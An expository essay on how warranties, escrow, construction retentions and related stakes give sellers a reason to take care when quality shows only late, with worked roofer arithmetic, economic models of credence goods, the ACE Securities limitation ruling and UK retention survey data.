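# Warranties, clawbacks and deferred pay as answers to quality revealed late

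## Goods whose quality shows late, and what it takes to make care pay

Buyers often pay for work long before anyone can tell whether it was good. A new roof may keep the rain out for three winters and leak in the fourth. A patient may recover from an operation and never learn whether it was necessary. The seller, who knows this, can save money or trouble by working carelessly, and will have been paid before any damage appears. Markets and courts respond with warranties, escrow, deferred pay, clawbacks, reputation and malpractice liability, all of which leave the seller with something to lose after the sale. This stake may be money, future business or, for an AI model in training, reward. The economic theory of the problem dates from the 1970s, and its standard examples are mechanics, doctors and corrupt officials. The same problem arises with AI agents sold as a service, and with models whose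 training depends on outcomes that arrive long after the action.

### What a buyer can see, and when

A buyer can judge some qualities of a product before paying and others only afterwards. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) restates a distinction he drew in 1970 between these two kinds of quality. He calls a quality that the buyer can determine by inspection, such as the style of a dress, a search quality. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, because nobody can determine it before buying the can. An experience good is a good whose quality the buyer learns only by using it.

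In Nelson's account, the buyer's main power over the seller of such a good is the choice of whether to buy it again. That works tolerably well for tuna but much less well for a roof, which a household may buy once in thirty years, although Nelson also counts sales that come through recommendations from relatives and friends.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Economists have since used "credence good" in two senses, and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace both to Darby and Karni. Some authors mean a good whose quality the buyer never observes. The buyer knows he wants organic vegetables, electricity from a low-emissions plant, or tuna from boats that spare dolphins, but cannot see whether he got it. Other authors mean a good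 where only the expert knows what the buyer needs. The owner of a broken car can see that it runs again after the repair, but does not know which repair it required. The categories fit particular qualities better than whole products; tuna, for example, has been used to illustrate both experience and credence qualities. A few works combine the two senses of "credence good". *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) begins with properties that the consumer cannot detect even after consumption, then adds that a consumer who can tell which service he received may still not know whether he needed it.

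For repairs, medicine and advice, the more useful definition of a credence good is the one based on the buyer's need. It is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, so the buyer may be unable to judge it even afterwards. Dulleck and colleagues, who also ran a large laboratory test of such markets, contrast car repairs with wine. A wine drinker gets more pleasure from each step up in quality and, given the prices, knows which bottle he prefers, whereas a car owner gains nothing from a repair beyond the one that suffices and cannot tell which one that is.

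*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways the seller of a credence good can cheat: undertreatment (the service is too slight to solve the problem), overtreatment (a cheaper service would have solved it) and overcharging (the bill lists work that nobody did). The kind of cheating a customer should fear depends on what he can observe. If his car needs only a minor repair, and he pays only if it runs but cannot see the work, a dishonest mechanic will do the minor repair and bill for a major one, since doing the major one would only add cost. If the customer asks for the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work he did not do, but he may profit from replacing parts that were fine.

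### Late, unseen, or seen but not traceable

"The buyer can't judge the work" describes at least three problems, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Quality may be hard to judge only because the outcome comes late. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a mechanic who replaces only the gasket of a broken car cooler, which may then work for some days before leaking again. The owner can discover this without expertise by waiting. When delay is the only problem, it is enough to keep the seller financially responsible until the outcome is known. The remaining questions are how long to wait and how much the waiting costs.

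In other cases waiting never helps, because the outcome looks the same whatever the seller did. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons 1997) gives the example of a mechanic who changes brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty. The same problem arises when a surgeon removes a healthy appendix. Unnecessary work like this can be detected only by someone who knows independently what the customer needed, so researchers have sent in customers whose needs they knew. In a Swiss experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, reviewed by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The experimenters count all 50 recommendations as fraudulent, which seems harsh, since some of the dentists may have honestly misread the patient's teeth. Either way, an ordinary patient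 would have had no means of finding out that the treatment was unnecessary.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Swiss study, via Emons, in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. This fits the pattern, but it is weaker evidence than the dental visits because doctors' families may differ from other people in health as well as in knowledge.

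In other cases, the buyer sees that the outcome is bad but can't tell who, if anyone, is to blame. Emons's example is a wisdom tooth that hurts although it was in perfect condition at the last checkup; the toothache does not prove that the dentist left out a necessary treatment. A leaking roof may be due to the roofer's poor work, a storm, or an electrician who drilled through the tiles two years later. In a milder version of this problem, the customer knows what went wrong but can't prove it to anyone else. Dulleck and Kerschbamer allow for this by assuming that the customer observes whether the problem persists but may be unable to verify it. Courts need proof that a disinterested outsider can check, so the customer's own certainty is not enough.

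Most roofs present a mixture. The leak comes late, the owner will certainly notice it, and there may be an argument about the cause.

### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Some roofers are unskilled, and their roofs leak however hard they try. Others are skilled but skimp when nobody is watching. The first problem is hidden quality, which is settled before the contract, and the second is hidden effort, which the seller chooses afterwards. Hidden effort gives rise to moral hazard, the temptation to take less care because the other party cannot see it.

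Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that experts may differ privately in ability and that the effort they put into a diagnosis may be unobservable. They leave both out of their model as less specific to credence goods, though not less important. Their expert knows exactly what the customer needs and decides whether to be honest about it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's later review treats effort as a moral hazard problem that arises when the expert must do costly and unobservable work to identify the right service.

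A stake gives the skilled roofer a reason to stop skimping. The unskilled roofer cannot respond by doing better work, but he will forfeit the stake more often, so the same contract is worth less to him and he may not offer it. Without a stake, buyers who cannot tell roofers apart pay them all the same price, and if good work costs more, the trade stops being worthwhile for good roofers first. Keeping unskilled sellers out and getting skilled ones to take care are both useful, but the calculations below cover only care.

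### The stake condition

Suppose a roofer charges 20,000 for a new roof, and careful work costs him 2,000 more than careless work. A carefully built roof has a 5% chance of leaking within five years, compared with 45% for a carelessly built one. The owner cannot see any difference on the day of payment.

Suppose that the roofer loses a stake *S* whenever the roof leaks and somebody traces the leak to him, and that the chance of tracing a leak is *p*. If he works carefully, his expected cost is 2,000 + *p* × 0.05 × *S*. If he works carelessly, it is *p* × 0.45 × *S*. Care is at least as cheap for him when

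*p* × (0.45 − 0.05) × *S* ≥ 2,000.

Nothing here is peculiar to roofs, and the general form is the stake condition:

**probability of tracing a failure to the seller × extra failure probability from carelessness × stake ≥ cost of care.**

Carelessness must add at least as much to the roofer's expected loss as it saves him. If the owner can trace every leak to the roofer, the stake must be at least 2,000 / 0.40 = 5,000. At that stake, the careful roofer spends 2,000 on care and expects to lose 250 to bad luck, for a total of 2,250, which is also what the careless roofer expects to lose. If the owner can trace only half of the leaks, the stake must be at least 10,000. If he can trace only one in ten, it must be at least 50,000, which is two and a half times the price of the roof.

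The size of the stake depends on the gap between the two leak probabilities, not on their level. Had carelessness raised the risk from 5% to just 15%, the stake would have to be 20,000, the whole price, even with perfect tracing. A stake is therefore hard to use for work where care makes only a small difference to a noisy outcome. The level of risk affects what the arrangement costs an honest seller. If careful roofs leaked 45% of the time and careless ones 85%, a stake of 5,000 would still suffice, but the careful roofer would expect to lose 2,250 of it. He would want a higher price to make up for that, and a still higher one if he disliked risk.

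Making the roofer pay for the damage he causes may not be enough to make him take care if the owner cannot trace every leak to him. Say that a leak costs the owner 8,000, and that care costs the roofer 2,000 per roof and prevents 40 leaks in every 100 roofs. Care is then worth 3,200 per roof to the owner, so both sides should want it. If the owner can trace every leak to the roofer, compensation of 8,000 per leak gives him ample reason to take care. If the owner can trace only half, the roofer's expected loss from carelessness is 0.5 × 0.40 × 8,000 = 1,600, which is less than the cost of care, so he skimps. Compensation then has to exceed the harm to make up for the leaks that the owner cannot trace.

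The loss must also be larger if it comes later. If the roofer discounts the future at 10% a year, losing 5,000 in five years matters as much to him as losing about 3,100 today. For the later loss to matter as much as losing 5,000 today, it must be 5,000 × 1.1⁵, or about 8,050. If half of the leaks also go untraced, it must double to about 16,100, roughly four fifths of everything the owner pays him.

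The condition shows whether a larger stake can make up for each of the buyer's three difficulties. Lateness shrinks the stake through discounting, and a larger stake can offset that. Poor tracing lowers *p*, which a larger stake can also offset, up to a point. If nobody ever observes the outcome, *p* is zero and no stake is large enough.

Warranties and similar stakes fail to deter overtreatment for a different reason. A roofer who replaces a whole roof when a patch would have done leaves a roof that is, if anything, less likely to leak. A stake he loses only if the roof leaks does nothing to stop him and may even encourage him. Dulleck and Kerschbamer accordingly list warranties among the remedies for undertreatment. Their remedy for overtreatment is the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which removes the profit from unnecessary services.

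In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) analysed an official who weighs the value of a bribe against the chance of being caught and losing a well-paid post. A government can raise the wage until the bribe is no longer worth the risk, and can recoup the expense by charging recruits an entrance fee. The roofer makes the same comparison, with 2,000 of saved labour and materials in place of the bribe.

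### What the condition takes for granted

The arithmetic assumes that the roofer will still be in business when the leak appears. If there is a 30% chance that his firm has closed by then, and nobody else is holding the money, the stake must rise from 5,000 to about 7,150, before any discounting. Even the higher figure assumes that he doesn't plan the closure. If he plans to close the firm in year three, he knows that he will never pay, so a larger threatened loss gives him no more reason to take care.

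The roofer must also foresee the loss when he does the work. A penalty that a legislature introduces afterwards cannot improve a roof that is already up, though it may improve the next one. He also acts on his own estimate of the odds, which may be wrong. Suppose he loses 5,000 if the roof leaks, and skimping raises the chance of a leak by 40 percentage points. If he believes it raises the chance by only 10 points, he will expect to lose 500 by skimping, when the true figure is 2,000. He will then skimp whenever it saves him more than 500, without realizing how much risk he is adding.

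He must also be able to bear the loss. Someone who has 3,000 cannot lose 5,000, whatever the terms of the contract. If he skimps, he saves 2,000 and his expected loss is only 1,200. *Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good Under Limited Liability* (Bester and Ouyang, 2018) studies a version of this problem in which the expert may also misrepresent what the consumer needs. Limited assets matter most where tracing is poor, because the required stake there exceeds what an ordinary firm owns.

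Finally, somebody has to judge the outcome reasonably well, both catching failures and avoiding false blame. Suppose that the owner of a sound roof successfully blames the roofer for damage one time in ten, and that the roofer is still held responsible for every real leak. The careful roofer now loses the stake with probability 14.5% and the careless one with probability 50.5%. The gap narrows from 40 percentage points to 36, and the necessary stake rises from 5,000 to about 5,560. False blame weakens the incentive because part of the punishment no longer depends on what the roofer did. It also falls mainly on careful roofers, because more of their roofs are sound and therefore open to false complaints.

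The six devices differ in what the seller stands to lose and in who holds it in the meantime. Under a warranty, a roofer promises to repair, replace or pay if the roof fails within a stated time. He stands to lose the cost of keeping that promise, and he holds that money himself. In escrow, a third party holds money and releases it once agreed conditions are met. Retention is similar, but the buyer keeps back part of the price until defects have had time to appear. Deferred pay is pay that a worker has earned but the employer still holds, often on condition that the results last. Cancelling it before delivery is called malus. With a clawback, the worker already has the money and may well have spent it, and the employer has only a legal claim to get it back. When reputation is at stake, the seller could lose the profit on future work, which nobody holds yet, and the loss depends on whether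 later customers hear about the leak. Malpractice liability puts the seller's general assets, or his insurer's, at risk. He doesn't owe anything for a bad outcome alone, because the court asks whether he met the standard of care, meaning how a competent practitioner would have acted given what was known at the time.

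## Warranties: the seller promises to pay if the product fails

A roofer who promises to pay 5,000 if the roof leaks within five years insures the owner against part of the damage, gives himself a reason to do the job properly, and may persuade the owner that his roofs are good. Economists have often analysed these functions separately, and not all of them require the same warranty.

*Warranties* (Wehrt 1998), a survey of the economic literature, starts with insurance as the only reason for a warranty. Suppose that nobody can influence how often roofs leak and that both sides know the average rate. A roofer with many customers can treat leaks as a predictable expense, whereas a single leak is a serious loss to a household. An owner who dislikes risk will want full compensation, say 8,000 for a leak that costs him 8,000, and will pay a higher price to get it.

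An insurance company could do this job as well as the roofer, but it would struggle with the other two. If the roofer's work determines how often roofs leak, and he must pay the full 8,000 each time, he will spend money on care as long as it saves him more than it costs. If an insurer pays instead, he has that incentive only if the insurer charges more to cover a bad roofer's work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, thought such pricing was rare and concluded that the seller should provide the insurance.

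### What the promise costs a good roofer and a bad one

The argument that warranties signal quality depends on their costing careless sellers more than careful ones. A promise to pay 5,000 if the roof fails has an expected cost of 250 for the careful roofer and 2,250 for the careless one. But the careful roofer has also spent 2,000 on care, so their total costs are equal. The careful roofer can charge less only if the promise is larger than 5,000.

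| Promised payment | Careful roofer: care plus expected payments | Careless roofer: expected payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 2,150 | 1,350 |
| 5,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 8,000 | 2,400 | 3,600 |

If the standard promise is 3,000, the careless roofer can match it and still undercut the careful roofer by 800. If it is 8,000, the careful roofer can undercut the careless one by 1,200. At 5,000 neither can undercut the other. This is the same figure we got from the stake condition for one roofer choosing between careful and careless work.

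Wehrt describes competition between a reliable manufacturer and an unreliable one in the same way. Under full warranties, customers choose the firm whose production cost and expected damage add up to less, even if its product is worse. If care cost 4,000 per roof, the careless roofer would win even with a promise to pay 8,000 for a failed roof. That would be the right outcome, because care prevents only 3,200 of damage per roof.

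### How buyers draw the conclusion

In Michael Spence's 1977 model, as Grossman describes it, many sellers compete and the better firms offer larger warranties. Buyers can infer quality from a warranty because they know how warranties and quality are related in the market. Someone buying a new kind of product from the only firm that makes it would find that hard to know.

Grossman therefore considers a single seller who deals with each customer only once. He begins with facts that anyone can check after the sale. In his example, a seller has a box that could hold up to 100 apples, and he may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If he says that the box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

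A similar argument works for warranties, where the buyer cannot check quality but can see whether the product fails. Suppose an owner would pay at most 24,000 for a roof with a warranty that fully compensates him for a leak, which would cost him 8,000. Grossman takes quality as fixed, so the careless roofer here is one whose roofs leak more. After expected warranty payments, the good roofer keeps 23,600 of the price and the bad one keeps 20,400. Suppose a roofer instead offers a roof without a warranty for 22,000. A good roofer would keep 1,600 less than with the warranty, so the offer must come from a bad one. The owner refuses because a bad roofer's unwarranted roof is worth at most 20,400 to him. Any discount that leaves the roofer better off without the warranty is too small to compensate the owner for losing it.

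In Grossman's equilibrium, good and bad sellers all offer the same full warranty at the same price. The owner cannot tell from the warranty how good the roof is, but he is equally well off either way. Spence's model instead predicts that better products come with larger warranties.

Both arguments depend on several premises:

- The seller knows how likely the product is to fail.
- A court can establish afterwards whether it failed.
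- The chance of failure depends on the seller and not on the buyer.
- Buyers claim when the product fails, and the seller is still there to pay.
- Buyers understand the terms and draw the right conclusion from them.

The requirement that a court can establish failure is often easier to meet than the others. In Grossman's example, a car's construction is hard to assess even after purchase, but anyone can see when the car has broken down.

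A seller can use a warranty to communicate only what he knows about the product. Wehrt distinguishes manufacturing flaws, which affect some units, from design flaws, which affect all of them. A firm that knows of a design flaw will not offer a warranty, but a firm that has overlooked the flaw will offer a warranty in good faith and wrongly reassure buyers. This matters most for new products, the case Grossman built his model for.

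Some buyers never claim on their warranties. Golding's *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality When Some Consumers Do Not Seek Redress* points out that the early signalling models assume they all do. Unclaimed leaks weaken the promise just as untraceable ones do. If only 40% of owners with leaks claim, the promised payment must rise from 5,000 to 12,500 to compensate. A roofer who expects to close his firm before the leaks appear can match any promise without expecting to pay anything. Wehrt therefore credits the legal system with making warranties believable, and leaves out firms that dissolve before their defects show.

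Buyers may also misjudge the risk. According to Wehrt, Spence showed that if buyers care only about average cost and systematically underestimate how often products fail, a competitive market will offer no warranties. In Wehrt's example, an owner thinks roofs fail a third as often as they do. He believes that careless roofers' roofs leak 15% of the time, so he expects 1,200 of damage if he buys one without a warranty. A careful roofer offering a full warranty must charge 2,400 more, so the owner chooses the careless roofer and no warranty. The true expected damage is 3,600, so he would have done better to pay for the careful roofer and the warranty. Wehrt's preferred remedy is to allow comparative advertising, since the careful roofer has a strong incentive to publish his rival's failure rate.

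Other buyers trust a guarantee too much because they have not read or understood its terms. *Contractual structures and consumer misperceptions* finds that such buyers overestimate quality and that firms can profit from the mistake, with supporting evidence from television infomercials. A guarantee that sounds generous but covers little is cheap for a bad seller to offer, so an attentive buyer learns very little from it.

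### When the buyer can cause the failure

For most durable goods, both the buyer and the seller affect the chance of failure. *Usage Heterogeneity and Extended Warranties* (1995) reports that 14% of washing machines had ever needed repair in households that did one to four loads a week, compared with 25% in households that did more than eight. The pattern held across brands, though the owners estimated their own loads. A manufacturer that pays for every breakdown is paying partly for how much its customers use their machines, even when they aren't careless.

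A warranty also weakens the buyer's reason to look after the product. Suppose the buyer of a roof can have the gutters cleared for 600 over five years. A carefully built roof leaks 5% of the time with clear gutters and 30% with blocked ones. A carelessly built roof leaks 45% of the time with clear gutters and 50% with blocked ones. Both seller and buyer should take care, because that gives the lowest total of spending and damage, 3,000 per roof.

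With a full warranty of 8,000, a leak costs the owner nothing, so he neglects the gutters. When the gutters are blocked, the roofer's care lowers the risk of a leak by only 20 percentage points, which saves him an average of 1,600 but costs him 2,000. He therefore skimps too, and the total cost rises to 4,000. With no warranty, the roofer skimps because leaks cost him nothing. A promise between 5,000 and 5,600 is large enough to make the roofer careful and leaves the owner enough of the loss that he clears the gutters.

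No such range exists when each side can do a little more or a little less. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, analysed this problem, and Wehrt sets out the mathematics. Let *f* be the chance of failure, *l* the loss, *w* the warranty payment, *x* what the seller spends on quality and *y* what the buyer spends on care. Each should spend until the last unit of money prevents one unit of loss:

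−(∂*f*/∂*x*) × *l* = 1 and −(∂*f*/∂*y*) × *l* = 1.

The seller, however, counts only the payment he avoids, and the buyer counts only the part of the loss that the warranty leaves uncovered:

−(∂*f*/∂*x*) × *w* = 1 and −(∂*f*/∂*y*) × (*l* − *w*) = 1.

The seller takes the right amount of care only if *w* = *l*, and the buyer only if *w* = 0, so the best compromise normally lies in between. At full coverage, the seller spends the right amount on care and the buyer spends far too little. A small cut in coverage therefore does almost no harm to the seller's care and usefully increases the buyer's. The same reasoning in reverse favours some coverage over none. Wehrt adds that the argument requires more coverage to raise the seller's spending and lower the buyer's. This is not always the case, as the roofer who skimps under full coverage shows.

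Rewriting the contract cannot remove this conflict as long as the buyer receives whatever the seller pays. The roofer and the owner would both face the whole loss only if the roofer paid 8,000 for a leak and the owner received nothing.

When a product's failure depends partly on the buyer's care, a larger warranty may not signal higher quality. Lutz (1988), in *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard*, used a model very similar to Grossman's but included effort by the buyer that nobody else can observe. In the published version, Lutz (1989) showed that a seller may signal high quality with a low warranty and a low price.

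Gutters are one example of how this can happen. The owner of a good roof neglects them under a warranty of 6,000 but clears them under one of 5,000, so lowering the warranty cuts a good roofer's expected payments from 1,800 to 250, a saving of 1,550. A bad roofer who copies him saves only 750, because his roofs leak almost as often with clear gutters. If the good roofer also cuts his price by 1,000, he still gains 550, while a bad roofer who did the same would lose 250.

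### What warranties actually cover

George Priest proposed a different account in 1981, called the investment theory. Under this theory, a warranty's terms assign each loss to whoever can prevent it or insure against it more cheaply. For example, the manufacturer covers a motor sealed inside the machine and the buyer bears damage from misuse, whether or not anyone learns about quality from the contract.

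The terms Wehrt describes fit this account better than simple signalling. When he wrote, warranties often lasted one year and seldom three or more, although many durable goods last over ten. They commonly excluded failures caused by aggressive use or skipped maintenance, and coverage often lapsed if the buyer tried to open the product. Internal parts that the buyer could not reach often had longer coverage. A firm that only wanted to advertise its reliability would have little reason to make these distinctions. Wehrt argues, against Priest, that some losses cannot be assigned to one side. A car engine needs both correct adjustment at the factory and sensible driving, and a breakdown may not reveal which was missing.

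Buyers' carelessness only partly explains why warranties are so limited. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer more warranties, and noted that people buy theft insurance from insurers, who also face careless customers, but not from the firm that sold them the burglar alarm. *Why Do We Observe Minimal Warranties?* suggests that extended warranties from independent insurers are part of the reason. Customers who buy them drive up the manufacturer's own warranty costs, which makes the manufacturer willing to offer less coverage.

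Comparing the warranties of reliable and unreliable brands would not settle which theory is right. More generous warranties from reliable brands would support Spence, while more generous warranties from unreliable brands would be consistent with Lutz. No relation between reliability and warranty coverage would be consistent with Grossman. A warranty's exclusions are more informative because they show which risks the seller refuses to bear.

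When quality shows late, the most important term of a warranty is its length. *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) explains short coverage, too, as a compromise between encouraging the seller to take care and encouraging the buyer to do so. *Warranties, Durability, and Maintenance* (Lutz and Dybvig, 1989) derives a "block warranty", with high coverage for an initial period and none afterwards. A very large payment for failures within a very short period would in principle give both sides the right incentives, but the buyer might wreck the product to collect it.

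Suppose the roof's leaks are spread evenly over the five years, so that carelessness adds 8 percentage points of risk in each. A one-year warranty would then have to pay 25,000 per leak to make care worthwhile, which is more than the price of the roof. An owner would collect 25,000 for 8,000 of damage, and might be tempted to cause a leak or make one worse. If the warranty paid only for the damage, it would cost a careless roofer on average 640 more than a careful one, well short of the 2,000 he saves by being careless.

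### Mortgage loans and the date on which time starts to run

American mortgage securities came with a similar promise. A bank or other sponsor bought thousands of home loans and passed them to a trust, which sold certificates to investors and paid them from the borrowers' instalments. The investors could not easily inspect the loans, so the sponsor warranted facts about them and agreed to buy back any loan that did not fit the description.

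*ACE Securities Corp. v DB Structured Products, Inc* (2015), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, concerned 8,815 loans and $500 million of certificates. On 28 March 2006 the sponsor, DB Structured Products, made more than 50 statements about the loans' credit quality and characteristics as of that day. Under the contract, the investors had no duty to check them. If a statement proved false, the sponsor had to cure the defect within 60 days of notice or repurchase the loan within 90, and there was no other remedy.

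Within a few years, defaults and late payments had cost the trust and its investors almost $330 million. Two investment funds hired a firm to examine some of the loans, and 99% of those it examined allegedly broke at least one warranty about the borrower's income, debts or occupancy of the home. The court did not rule on this allegation, and the funds commissioned the review while preparing to sue, so it is not neutral evidence of how bad the whole pool was.

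The funds sued on 28 March 2012, six years to the day after the contract, and asked for $250 million. New York allows six years for contract claims, but the sponsor's 90 days to repurchase had not yet passed, so the suit was premature. The trustee took over with its own complaint in September, when the sponsor still had not repurchased any loans.

The trustee argued that the sponsor broke its promise only when it refused to buy back the loans, so the six years for suing should run from the refusal. The trial judge agreed, but an appeal court reversed him and the Court of Appeals upheld the reversal. The sponsor had promised that certain facts were true on 28 March 2006. If they were false, it broke the promise that day, and the right to demand repurchase was only the remedy. In New York, the time limit for a contract claim starts at the breach, even if the injured party has not discovered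 it and the result is harsh. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2015) called the decision highly anticipated.

The court contrasted the case with an earlier one, *Bulova Watch*, in which the seller of a roof had guaranteed for 20 years to make any necessary repairs at its own expense. That guarantee was a separate promise of future service, so a new six-year period to sue began each time the seller failed to repair. Parties may write such a promise into any contract, but the mortgage sponsor had not. The court understood why a sponsor wouldn't, since a loan may default after 10 or 20 years for reasons unrelated to what the sponsor said about it.

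A warranty of present facts thus spares the seller from paying for a borrower's later illness or a fall in house prices, so what he pays depends more closely on what he did. But the buyer must find the false statement before the time limit expires. In *ACE*, someone had to notify the sponsor by about 29 December 2011 to give it the required 90 days and still sue in time. The funds wrote to the trustee on 12 January 2012, and the trustee first notified the sponsor on 8 February. A tolling agreement, in which both sides agree to pause the time limit, might have saved the claim, but the trustee did not obtain one. A sponsor deciding in 2006 how closely to check its loans could therefore expect not to have to repurchase a loan whose defect was unlikely to be noticed for six years.

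## Escrow and retention: money held back until defects can appear

The investors in *ACE* had to sue because the sponsor already had their money. A buyer can avoid this by keeping back part of the price, called a retention, or by placing that part in escrow with a third party, called the escrow agent. Buyers of whole companies also use earn-outs, paying part of the price only if the company later meets a target, such as a level of sales.

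Under a warranty, the roofer has the money and the owner must collect it from him. If the money is in escrow, it matters much less whether the roofer is still in business. Under the warranty, a 30% chance that his firm would close raised the necessary stake from 5,000 to about 7,150, but in escrow 5,000 is still enough. Even a roofer who plans to wind up his firm in year three and keep what is left will want the 5,000 back in year five. But if the firm goes bankrupt, its creditors will get any money the escrow agent releases, so a roofer who expects bankruptcy has no reason to protect the deposit. The owner can still draw on it if the roof leaks.

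Holding the money back also changes who has to start a dispute. Suppose that pursuing a claim costs either side 1,500. Under a warranty, an owner whose leak did 1,000 of damage will not pursue a claim. If the owner has instead retained 1,000 and refuses to release it, the roofer will not pursue a claim, even if his work was perfect. In small disputes, whoever has the money therefore tends to keep it. With escrow, neither side has it, so the result depends on what the agent must do if nobody acts. The owner has to start the dispute if the agent must pay the roofer on a fixed date unless the owner objects, while the roofer has to start it if the agent may pay only with the owner's signature.

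### From deposit to release

Suppose the owner and the roofer agree to put 5,000 of the 20,000 into escrow for five years. When the roof is finished, the owner pays 15,000 to the roofer and 5,000 to the agent, perhaps a bank or a solicitor. The contract defines a failure as water coming in because of how the roofer built the roof. It also sets out how and by what date the owner must report a failure.

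In year four, a bedroom ceiling gets wet. The owner sends a notice to the roofer and the agent, and the agent freezes the money. The roofer has 30 days to repair the roof, accept the claim or contest it. He contests it, blaming an electrician who drilled through the tiles. The agent knows nothing about roofs, so the contract names a surveyor to decide and makes the loser pay her fee. She finds that the roofer fitted the flashing badly, and the agent pays the owner 5,000. If she had blamed the electrician, or if five years had passed without a notice, the agent would have paid the roofer.

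The parts of this contract correspond to the terms in the stake condition. The deposit is the stake, and the length of the inspection period determines how many of the extra leaks caused by carelessness count against the roofer. The surveyor's skill determines how often she correctly traces a leak to him and how often she blames him for someone else's mistake.

An online marketplace that holds a buyer's payment until he confirms delivery needs an inspection period of only a few days, because he will notice at once if the parcel is missing or broken. That period is too short to reveal that a new phone's battery will fail next year.

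Someone who buys a company needs longer to find defects, since unpaid taxes or overstated sales may come to light months or years after the sale. He can put part of the price in escrow to cover claims for them. An earn-out, which makes part of the price depend on the company's results after the sale, leaves the seller more exposed. The seller depends on the buyer's solvency unless the contract requires the buyer to set the money aside. The buyer also now runs the company, and he can avoid the payment by cutting advertising or moving customers to another of his businesses so that the company misses a sales target. Even under an honest buyer, the company may miss the target because of a recession, and the seller then loses money for reasons unrelated to the quality of what he sold.

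### What a 5% retention can secure

Retention is common in British construction. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Retention Payments in the Construction Industry* (2017) puts the typical amount at 5% of the contract price. The customer releases half of it when the work is complete and the rest after a period for defects to appear, usually 12 months, or 24 in house building. The department estimated that customers in England held back about £4.5 billion over a year, with a range of £3.2 billion to £5.9 billion.

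For our roofer, a 5% retention is 1,000. Even if the owner kept all of it for five years, carelessness would cost the roofer only 0.40 × 1,000 = 400 in expected losses, while saving him 2,000. On the usual terms, the owner would return 500 at completion and hold the other 500 for one year, during which carelessness adds 8 percentage points to the risk of a leak. The expected loss is then 40, a fiftieth of what carelessness saves him. The owner can still sue for the rest of the damage, but the retention by itself gives the roofer almost no reason to be careful.

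The retention gives the roofer a much better reason to come back and fix things. Once a defect has appeared, he no longer weighs the chance of one, only the cost of the repair against the money he would forfeit. He will spend 200 replacing a slipped tile to collect 500, but he will not spend 6,000 relaying the roof. According to the UK Government's *Late payment consultation*, firms that answered a recent government consultation said the money withheld rarely, if ever, covered the cost of defects or of a contractor's insolvency. Many of these firms wanted retentions abolished, so they had a reason to say this, but the roofer's figures support them on larger defects.

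Few contractors could afford the obvious remedy, a larger retention. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy cites a KPMG analysis that put contractors' average profit margin in 2014 at just over 1%. At that margin, a contractor makes little more than 200 on a job worth 20,000, so a retention of 1,000 is already nearly five times the profit.

### Buyers who keep money they owe

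A customer who holds a retention has an interest-free loan from the contractor for as long as he can avoid repaying it. He also decides, at least at first, whether the contractor has fixed the defects. *Rethinking Retentions*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, describes customers who refuse to issue the notice that releases the money, or who deduct the "cost" of alleged defects.

The best evidence on how often retentions are paid late or not in full comes from a survey that the research firm Pye Tait carried out for the government in 2017. Of the contractors who had retentions held in the previous three years, 71% had experienced delays in getting the money. Main contractors, who deal directly with the client, did not get their retentions back in full at completion on about 11% of their contracts, compared with about 36% for subcontractors.

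These figures do not show how much of the money customers kept unfairly, because subcontractors may also leave more defects. When Pye Tait asked why the money had not been paid, at least half the main contractors said a subcontractor had not come back to fix defects. No subcontractors gave that reason. About a fifth of them mentioned a dispute over defects, and a quarter had asked for the money and then given up. Only 27 main contractors answered, compared with 127 subcontractors, and both groups had an interest in blaming the other. The department concluded it could not tell from the survey how much of the non-payment was justified.

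Whatever the true share, customers who keep the money unfairly weaken the incentive that retention is supposed to create. A subcontractor who expects to lose 1,000 however well he works has no reason to come back and earn it. For him, the retention is a lower price, and he may raise his bid to compensate. In the survey, 18% of contractors said they added at least the full retention to their bids. A higher price does not by itself undermine the purpose of retentions, although the department thought it did, because the contractor still forfeits the money if he ignores a defect. The incentive is weakened when he raises his price because he never expects to get the retention back.

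### When the holder goes bankrupt

Retention protects the buyer if the seller fails, but the seller may lose the retained money if the buyer becomes insolvent. When Carillion, a large British construction and services company, collapsed in 2018, its suppliers could not recover significant sums it had retained, according to *Rethinking Retentions*. Suppliers could lose this money even if their work had no defects.

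The Department for Business and Trade's *Late Payments* (2025) reports that most firms keep retentions in their main bank account, so when a firm fails, the contractors it owes are unsecured creditors, who have no special claim to the money and must share whatever is left with others. In the 2017 survey, 44% of contractors had lost retentions because a firm above them in the chain became insolvent. These losses occurred on only about 1% of their contracts but cost the affected contractors an average of £27,000 a year.

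Holding retention money in a ring-fenced account would protect contractors if the holder became insolvent, because the holder's creditors could not claim the money. The government considered making such accounts compulsory in 2017 and estimated that this would save contractors almost £230 million a year. Other creditors of the insolvent firms would lose the same amount, so the scheme would mostly change who bears the loss. Customers would also have less to gain by delaying the release of money they could not spend, though this benefit is harder to quantify.

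Even with a ring-fenced account, the payer may invent a defect if he would receive the money himself, so a neutral person is also needed to settle disputes. British law has given the parties to construction contracts a right to adjudication since 1996, yet two decades later most contractors in the survey had been paid late. Adjudication is little help to a subcontractor if it would cost him more than he is owed. Ministers now plan to let small suppliers take certain payment disputes to a public official, the Small Business Commissioner. As Travers Smith's *Commercial Contracts* (2026) explains, the larger business would typically pay the costs, which would make small claims worth pursuing.

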